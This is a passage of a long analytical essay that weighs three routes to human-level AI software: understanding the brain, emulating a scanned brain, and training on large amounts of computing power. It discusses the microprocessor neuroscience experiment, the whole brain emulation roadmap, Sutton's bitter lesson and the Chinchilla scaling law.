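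The comparison with a gas is too generous. A gas is predictable because it contains vast numbers of molecules that follow unchanging rules, whereas Kurzweil's history of computing contains only five successive technologies.

Kurzweil replied to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain repeats a limited number of structures. According to the excerpts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he took Allen to be saying that every structure and neural circuit is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible because the design of such a brain would require hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome contains. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, though he cut this to 300 million in his book the next year. He also mentioned the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control skilled movement. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Kurzweil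 still doesn’t understand the brain*, he had described it as a module of four types of neurons, repeated about ten billion times. On this view, researchers who understood one module and how the modules connect would not need to study every copy.

If Kurzweil is right, the complexity brake cannot add to the work indefinitely, because the inherited design is limited in size. He also accepted that learning adds a great deal of information. Circuits that grow from the same design can become very different after years of experience, so the brain may have both the variation that Allen and Greaves described and the repetition that Kurzweil described. Building a machine that learns for itself may require only the common design, but copying a particular adult's brain also requires the differences.

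However, repeated parts do not make a system easy to explain. A memory chip contains billions of nearly identical cells, and an engineer can understand one cell perfectly without knowing anything about the file stored across them all. The cerebellum may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against confusing its complexity with that of the cerebrum, the larger part of the brain that includes the cortex. Kurzweil himself described the cortical module as considerably more complex than the cerebellar one, and neuroscientists have not agreed that the cortex is built from copies of a single module.

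Kurzweil repeated that he wanted brain science to supply methods for AI, not a bottom-up copy of a whole brain. He acknowledged that much work in AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

### What later AI changed

AI has continued to progress without the deep scientific account of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought had to come first. Trained neural networks can now translate, hold conversations and write programs. Allen and Greaves also judged that AI research was far from producing an equivalent of the brain and unlikely to speed up. That view was reasonable in 2011, before the rise of deep learning, but it is much less plausible now.

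These networks belong to the route that Allen and Greaves called invention from scratch, so they are consistent with the list of routes. But they are evidence against the claim that understanding must come before invention. That claim also linked the three forecasts, and without it, slow progress in neuroscience is little reason to expect slow progress in AI.

Other parts of Allen and Greaves's essay are better supported. Neural networks needed new training methods as well as faster chips, as one would expect if hardware is not enough. Their success does not show that anyone understands the brain well or can duplicate one. Neural networks also disappointed researchers for decades before improving quickly, which resembles the irregular progress that Allen and Greaves described. Understanding can lag in AI too, because engineers can read every number in a trained network and still struggle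 to explain how it reaches an answer.

### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

Kurzweil's original plan depended on turning measurements of the brain into an account of how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested whether common neuroscience methods could do this for a system that engineers already understood. The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation that could run its software. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

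The simulation let them record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do for every neuron in a human brain. They also knew what a good explanation would look like. An engineer would explain the chip by describing what each part does and how data moves between the parts. Some circuits add numbers, registers hold them briefly, and a decoder turns each instruction into control signals, all in step with a clock.

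Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Nearly half of the transistors were not needed by any game, and nearly half were needed by all three. Some of the remaining few hundred were needed by only one. No part of the chip is dedicated to a particular game, so it would be a mistake to call any of these "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors perform elementary operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game can fail to start if it needs an operation that has been disabled.

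Several other methods gave results that were just as tempting to misread:

- Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors seemed to be tuned to brightness, as neurons in the visual system can be, though none had the job of representing it.
- They averaged the activity in small areas of the chip, as an electrode in a brain picks up the combined activity of many nearby cells. The averages fluctuated in ways that resembled brain rhythms, but these fluctuations did not explain the computation.
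- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few shared patterns. Some of these matched real signals, including the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But the patterns did not show how the chip carried out a program.

The methods therefore found real structure but not the explanation an engineer would give. The recordings were complete and free of noise, so missing data cannot have caused this failure. The result supports Allen and Greaves's view that better measurements do not necessarily bring understanding, and it casts doubt on Kurzweil's claim that models of the brain lagged only slightly behind the scans.

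It is less clear how far the result applies to brains, and Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is not a microprocessor. The chip carries out instructions one at a time, using the same few circuits for almost all of them, so no single transistor has a task that an observer could recognise in a game. Brain regions are more specialised. Damage to certain areas on the left side of the brain, for example, often impairs speech while leaving many other abilities intact, so lesions can reveal more about a brain than they did about the chip. The experiment also used only three behaviours. Researchers might have learned much more if they could write their own short programs for the chip, each testing a guess about one circuit.

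Still, the methods produced neat results that explained very little about the system, so neat results from a brain are not enough to show that anyone has explained it. The experiment also gives some support to Cannon's side. The enthusiasts' simulation could run the games without an explanation of them because the enthusiasts had the wiring diagram and knew how a transistor behaves. Nobody has such a simple and reliable model of a neuron.

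### If the software arrives last

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that a lag in software could make the transition to a singularity more abrupt. A singularity is software-limited if computers powerful enough for human-level AI become cheap before anyone has the software. Hardware keeps improving during the wait, and when the software arrives, it can use all of that improvement at once.

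Suppose again that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years, and that a million dollars' worth of hardware can now just run one human-level program. If the program already exists, that sum runs one copy at first and more as prices fall. If the program arrives twenty years later, the same sum runs 10,000 copies on the first day, and after a thirty-year delay it runs a million. An owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as the program's design allows.

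The owner of a skilled machine researcher could copy it in far less time than it takes to educate a person. If the copies worked on AI, they might soon find better software that could run on existing computers. People would then have less time to adapt than if each improvement had to wait for the next generation of chips.

The jump would be largest if a late insight produced a program that ran well on ordinary computers. If programs improve with each increase in computing power, as Moravec expected, developers would use much of the new hardware as it appears, and weaker systems would give some warning of stronger ones. Even then, the computers that trained a human-level system might be able to run many copies of it immediately, because training takes much more computing power than running a copy. The jump would still be limited, because many computers would be in use for other work and some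 research depends on slow physical experiments.

A large population of machine researchers might also find each improvement harder than the last. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, considers what would happen if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as itself. The next redesign would add only 19%. The factors 2^(1/2), 2^(1/4), 2^(1/8) and so on multiply to 2, so all the redesigns together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

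Nobody has measured how this difficulty grows, so the square is only an illustration. But claims of explosive growth also need evidence about that difficulty. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that too little evidence supports the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Shulman and Sandberg's point about spare hardware assumes less. If computers were cheap enough when the first human-level program arrived, thousands of copies could start work at once, even if none ever designed anything more intelligent than itself.

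## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Advocates of brain emulation hope to get the software of intelligence without waiting for a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* after an Oxford workshop with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a software model. A faithful enough model would behave essentially like the original brain, even if nobody could explain how either of them thinks.

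The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern computer run an old machine's programs by reproducing what the old processor and memory did with each stored bit. It doesn't simulate the currents inside the old chips, and the person who writes it doesn't need to know how the programs work.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t), and a function f gives its next state from the current state and the inputs I, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Another function, g, gives the outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It also emulates the first if its states change according to the same f, once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other.

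A model of a brain could not strictly meet this definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the random noise in a real brain, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

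### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

The argument depends on the difference between detailed knowledge of a piece of cortex and an understanding of its function. Detailed knowledge covers which parts it contains, how they connect and how they respond to signals. Understanding its function means knowing why it is organised that way and what it contributes to thought. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation mainly needs detailed knowledge, in the form of a database of the parts, plus the local rules by which their states change.

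One example is neurons that fire in a shared rhythm, which may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model will produce it even if the programmers have never heard of this theory of binding.

An emulation keeps the biological detail that Kurzweil's proposed region-by-region models would leave out, because its makers do not know which details the brain's abilities depend on.

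Even so, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to decide which data are relevant, and enough knowledge of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test a model. The roadmap and Allen and Greaves's bird analogy both require rules for how the parts work, so the remaining disagreement is about how much more researchers have to know.

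### From brain regions to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent a brain, adapted from a scheme by workshop participant John Fiala. From level 5 on, each level adds detail to the previous one.

| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | No estimate |
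| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons that spike, and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in the compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
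| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

Levels further down the table require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. A programmer working at level 1 would have to know what the brain computes, and emulation is meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. At level 10, well-understood mechanics would supply many of the rules, but the model would need 10²⁸ times as much computing power as one at level 3. The data also change from a small amount of complex information to a vast amount of simple information, such as the type and position of every molecule.

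The plan works only if the modeller can choose a practical level of detail and ignore everything below it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. It holds for computers, because a program's result depends on the bits and not on the exact currents that represent them, but not for turbulent fluids, where small eddies alter the large-scale flow. It can hold even when small causes have large effects, as long as the model includes causes of that size. So the finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions is worrying, but it does not rule out scale separation in the brain.

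Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. Their assumption that one does exist conflicts directly with a strong version of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. The brake slows copying as well as explanation if researchers keep finding smaller details that affect behaviour, but a copyist can ignore the remaining complexity if the details stop mattering below some level.

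In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Nobody had built an emulation that could test these specialists' expectations.

The roadmap also contains evidence that the simplest option in that range may be too simple. Level 4 includes point neurons, which are model neurons that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold but have no shape or internal chemistry. In real neurons, signals can interact within the branches, so that parts of a single cell act like small neural networks. Researchers have also linked about 200 chemical species to changes in synapses, though many of these may do the same few jobs.

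### Recording, mapping and running

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running that model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide it differently:

- **Recording activity.** Researchers measure how neurons fire in a living animal, using electrodes or molecules that glow when a cell is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how others respond.
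- **Mapping structure.** After the animal's death, they preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.
- **Running the model.** Programmers combine the map with equations for neurons and synapses, and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. They then connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can act and receive sensory input.

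Recording brain activity has become a separate capability because a map of the brain's structure leaves so much undetermined. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved challenge, though the hope in 2008 was that a good enough scan would reveal how each part functions. Recordings help to set the model's parameters, and recordings held back from the fitting can be used to test it. If the recordings and the map are to come from the same individual, the recordings must be made first, because mapping destroys the brain.

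The expected bottleneck has also changed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the later report, identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Faster chips do not help much without the data needed to set a model's parameters.

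### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

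The diary model fails because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect such a model to fail in situations unlike those in its training text. However, the example is hypothetical, and it is a better argument about copying a particular person than about intelligence in general, because a machine might be an excellent researcher without knowing anything about anyone's childhood.

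To draw the line in practice, the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists what a model needs to count as a minimal brain emulation:

1. It covers approximately all the neurons in the brain.
2. An accurate connectome, detailed enough to show synapses, constrains its connections.
3. It represents the diversity of cell types.
4. Its neurons are at least as detailed as point neurons.
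5. It operates on the timescale of spikes.

The website defines a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, while the full report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. Under either definition, a model can meet all five criteria and still behave nothing like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues intend the criteria only as an entry requirement and measure accuracy separately.

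The list also omits learning. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulated person whose synapses could not change would probably be severely confused and unable to form lasting new memories. A minimal emulation of a human brain could therefore fall well short of human-level software. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons uses a stricter standard, "biologically faithful emulation", which adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, non-neural cells, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body.

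### Whether copying avoids understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a computer could calculate what the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that the whole project assumes the mind is a computer, but that is a stronger assumption than they need. Meteorologists can calculate the weather without supposing that the atmosphere is a computer. The singularity argument depends only on how an emulation would behave, not on whether it would be conscious.

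A more practical objection is that researchers need to know which features of the brain are functionally relevant before they can choose what to copy. *Replication Ethics* (2017) makes this point and adds that nobody knows whether a description of neurons and synapses is enough. Copying everything would avoid the choice, but no scanner can record everything, and emulation at the level of detail at the bottom of the table is far beyond any computer.

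Even if a model had the right level of detail, many of its parameters would be missing. Sandberg and Bostrom say that estimating them from images is the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting scans. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, but they look the same as working synapses in electron microscope images, so a map could show a connection that carries no signal. They suggest adding a method that detects the receptor, but someone first had to discover that the receptor mattered.

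Fitting the model to recordings only partly solves the problem. Different combinations of ion-channel settings can make a model neuron fire in the same way, so a copy may not need the same settings as the original. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that the successful combinations are relatively isolated from one another, so rough values are unlikely to work.

Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes a possible shortcut. If neurons of the same type behave alike, researchers can model each type once and reuse the model throughout the brain, much as an engineer assumes that all resistors obey the same rule. This would greatly reduce the number of neuron models needed, although some estimates put the number of types as high as 10,000. Researchers would still need the strengths of individual synapses, which hold much of what a particular brain has learned.

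In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) are more pessimistic about finding the brain's rules at all. In 1950 Alan Turing wrote a short program that turned one number into another, and wagered that nobody could work out its calculations from the inputs and outputs within a thousand years. Thwaites and colleagues argue that the brain is much harder to work out because the number of candidate equations is unimaginably large. Measurements inside the brain narrow the search, but they doubt that sharper imaging or faster computers will narrow it enough in the foreseeable future.

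This is a strong argument against deducing how a whole brain works from its behaviour, but a weaker one against copying, because a connectome removes the need to guess how the parts connect. Researchers still have to find the rules for each kind of neuron and synapse, but those are smaller problems that they can study in isolated cells.

Checking the result also takes some understanding. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, notes that the purpose of an emulation determines how much detail it needs and which tests it must pass. Some tests need little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation retains the trained response. But a failure would be hard to interpret without some idea of how the circuit works, because the fault could lie in the scan, the tracing, the parameters or the level of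 detail.

Supporters answer that small animals can settle many of these questions by experiment. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, in which researchers collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals. They could then follow the 2008 roadmap's method of building the most detailed model possible, simplifying it step by step, and noting when its behaviour changes. If removing a protein from the model doesn't worsen its predictions of new recordings and responses to interference, the copy can probably do without that protein.

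This is a good answer to the problem of choosing a level, because it replaces a theory of what matters with a test. It is less certain to work for human brains. Schons acknowledges that the evidence comes from millimetre-sized organisms and that generalising to larger brains is speculative. A detail that doesn't affect a fly's grooming might matter for human language. Recording nearly every neuron in a mammal's brain will also probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules, using relationships learned in smaller animals.

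The critics are therefore right that copying a brain requires understanding, though much of what researchers must understand is how neurons and synapses work. Learning this is still a large scientific project, and its difficulty depends on how much fine detail the copy must include. But researchers could complete it without knowing how a brain plans or understands a sentence.

### Human-level software without a smarter design

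A successful emulation of an adult would have that person's memories and skills, provided the scan preserved them. An emulated chemist would already know chemistry, whereas a machine built from Kurzweil's compact design would have to learn it. Such an emulation would supply the human-level software that the singularity argument requires.

Software copied from a brain might be inefficient. An emulation at level 5 would need about 10²² FLOP/s, ten million times Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's abilities. If hardware improves tenfold every five years, closing that gap would take 35 years. To remove the unnecessary work, programmers would have to know which of the model's operations matter, and they would not learn that by copying the brain.

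For the same reason, the emulation would not show researchers how to make a better mind. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly say that researchers could know all the parts and their interactions without learning how these produce intelligence. Many fast copies of the emulated chemist might get through a great deal of research, but each would have the original's talents and limitations. Running a copy faster would produce the chemist's ideas sooner, but it would not produce ideas that the chemist could never have had.

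An emulation might eventually help people find a smarter design. Researchers could record every model neuron, alter a circuit and then restore it, none of which they can do with a living human brain. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated chip, but standard methods did not explain how it worked. Researchers could also try random changes and keep any that improved performance, without understanding why they helped. Nobody knows how often such changes would succeed in a system as interdependent as a brain. Until some did, gains would come from running more copies and running them faster, both of which depend on hardware.

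## The case that training on enough computing power finds the software

Emulation would take the software of intelligence from a brain that evolution and experience have already built. Other researchers expect to get it by training, which means choosing a general learning method, supplying data and computing power, and letting the computer find a program that works. If this succeeds, nobody has to understand or copy a brain, and when human-level software arrives depends much more on the supply of computing power.

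### Moravec and McCarthy on raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that weak computers were holding AI back. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, on a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 computer in his laboratory needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

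Moravec also compared AI to aviation, but he stressed that builders need a powerful enough engine before they can learn much from test flights. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try schemes that had been too slow to run.

Hans Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the current ideas in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he joked that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

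Moravec had also claimed that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy replied that, if so, they could demonstrate one on a slow computer. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. This is a very good objection to the claim about known solutions, but it has less force against programs that learn, because nobody can see whether a learning method works until training is finished, which can take billions of times longer than running the trained program once.

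By 1998 Moravec had evidence that faster computers change how people make programs. When computers reached 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them learned everything that way. Handwriting and speech recognition had developed in a similar way.

Moravec's forecasts are less encouraging. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected processing power to match his estimate for the brain. According to a post reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*, he was almost exactly right about the processing power, but human-level AI did not arrive, so computers of roughly the right power were evidently not enough by themselves. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 he was allowing another 20 to 30 years.

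### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research. General methods that make use of more computation, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task, and by a large margin. He gave four main cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. It tried moves, then replies to those moves, and so on, and chose the line that led to the best position. Researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of chess were dismayed.
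- **Go.** Programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Earlier researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Deep learning later took the same approach further.
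- **Vision.** Researchers used to program computers to look for edges and other features they had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features perform much better.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power. Search and learning can use as much computing power as becomes available. He therefore advised researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

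New Savanna (2026), a blog, recounts how a vision researcher spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more computing power beat them.

The cases are persuasive, but they relied on more human knowledge than Sutton's summary suggests. According to Moravec, the chess machine Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but it also had a large database of openings and endings, and grandmasters had helped to tune how it scored positions. Vision networks use convolution, a method people devised that applies the same small detector across the whole image because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The cases are also successes chosen in hindsight, and two of them are games, where exact rules let a program generate its own practice and determine who won.

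Kurzweil's 2001 plan depended on taking the starting design from the brain, a step that Sutton's advice would remove. Sutton's examples do not show that this step would fail, because they mostly concern researchers' ideas about how they themselves think, which may be much less useful than measurements of real neurons.

### How training works

A language model, which is a neural network that produces text, shows how little and how much people supply. Training has four ingredients.

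1. **An architecture.** Engineers choose a sequence of arithmetic operations that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which calculates how much each piece of text should draw on the pieces before it.
2. **An objective.** Engineers choose a score, the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. A language model has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.
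3. **Data.** Engineers collect and filter text, and a program splits it into tokens.
4. **Repeated adjustment.** The weights start as random numbers. The computer runs the network on a batch of text and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

The fourth step updates each weight w by the rule w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w. Here ∂L/∂w is the change in loss per unit change in the weight, and the learning rate η scales the update.

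A network that handles grammar and arithmetic correctly predicts text better, so adjusting the weights to improve prediction tends to produce such a network, without anyone writing in the rules. In this sense, training finds the software, while people decide what to search for and where.

Engineers also choose settings that training does not adjust. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including the learning rate, the batch size, the rule for updating the weights and the ratio of the network's width to its depth. Developers follow the first stage, called pretraining, with post-training, in which they may train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. People have to supply the examples and decide what to reward.

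Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained many small language models with different settings to measure how much the settings matter. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no regular relationship between size and loss. The relationship was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. The choice of settings mattered less for larger models. The share of randomly chosen combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. A computer can do much of this tuning by random search, so it doesn't necessarily require much human insight, but it uses computing power that the figure for a final training run leaves out.

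### What a scaling law predicts

The main quantitative evidence for this view is that loss falls in a regular way as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described such trends for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, since each token requires about six operations per parameter.

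In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

With these numbers, the formula can be applied to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

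L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

If developers use ten times as much computing power and increase both the parameters and the tokens by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten, the second and third terms fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to 1.921. This removes about a third of the loss that training can remove, and the next tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of what is left.

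The formula does not predict what a model will be able to do. In this example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%. Those figures do not show whether the larger model can prove a theorem that the smaller one cannot. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models and tasks on which larger models do worse.

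Some sudden jumps may come from the way researchers score a task. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a new ability.

Some evidence also suggests that loss is a useful guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models with the same training data and the same pretraining loss have about the same capabilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors in predicting loss grew as the gap widened between the training runs used to fit it and the larger runs it had to predict.

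The formula also covers only pretraining. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The comparison is rough, because changes in how a model splits text into tokens affect the loss, but it suggests that a forecaster who watched only the pretraining loss would have missed most of this progress.

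### Training runs and human lifetimes

A simple calculation compares training with the computation a person does while growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, then over 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) it performs:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has estimated the computing power used to train many large models.

| Model | Estimated training FLOPs | Epoch AI's confidence | Multiples of 10²⁴ |
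|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 150 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | 460 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 500 lifetimes' worth of operations. A computer of 1 MIPS, the kind most AI researchers had until 1990, would have needed about 32 billion years to perform one lifetime's worth. Those researchers could not have tested a learning method at that scale, however good it was. This supports Moravec's claim that slow computers held the field back.

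The multiples are very uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s makes GPT-4's training equal to anything from 2,000 lifetimes of brain computation to a fifth of one. Even if 21 lifetimes is right, that doesn't mean GPT-4 should have learned 21 times as much as a person.

One reason is that counting only the computation in a lifetime leaves out evolution. A language model starts from random weights, while a baby's brain grows from a design that natural selection refined over hundreds of millions of years by testing huge numbers of animals. The genome can store that design in under a gigabyte, but finding it may have taken vastly more computation than a brain does in a lifetime.

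It is unclear how much of that search engineers must repeat. Moravec thought intelligence might be fairly easy to find, since octopuses evolved large brains and quick learning independently of vertebrates. McCarthy added that most of the two billion years of evolution probably went into much simpler organisms, and that engineers can use designs evolution could never reach. Researchers also do their own search when they compare architectures and settings, and according to Lourie and colleagues these experiments now cost more than the final training run. In December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), which is equal to over 400 lifetimes of computing.

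The data differ as well. Someone who heard one word every second for 10⁹ seconds would hear a billion words. Chinchilla trained on 1,400 times that many tokens. But a person also sees, touches and acts, and can try things to find out what happens. People evidently learn far more from each word than language models do, though some of the difference may come from these other experiences and from the brain's inherited design.

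A trained program, unlike a brain, can be copied, so even very inefficient training can be worth paying for when a company spreads the cost over millions of users. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 56,000 times what a 20-watt brain uses in 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years).

### Better methods

Critics of the view that computing power is enough can point to Chinchilla itself. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computing power for Chinchilla, but made the network a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of tests.

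Developers had built their models too large partly because they followed Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, although *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model, which costs less to run.

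More recent evidence supports this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and in many cases considerably less. A reply in the thread quotes the company as saying that these include models that pushed the frontier of capabilities in 2026. If so, those models did it with at most a fifth of Grok 4's training computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that post-training leaves large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation.

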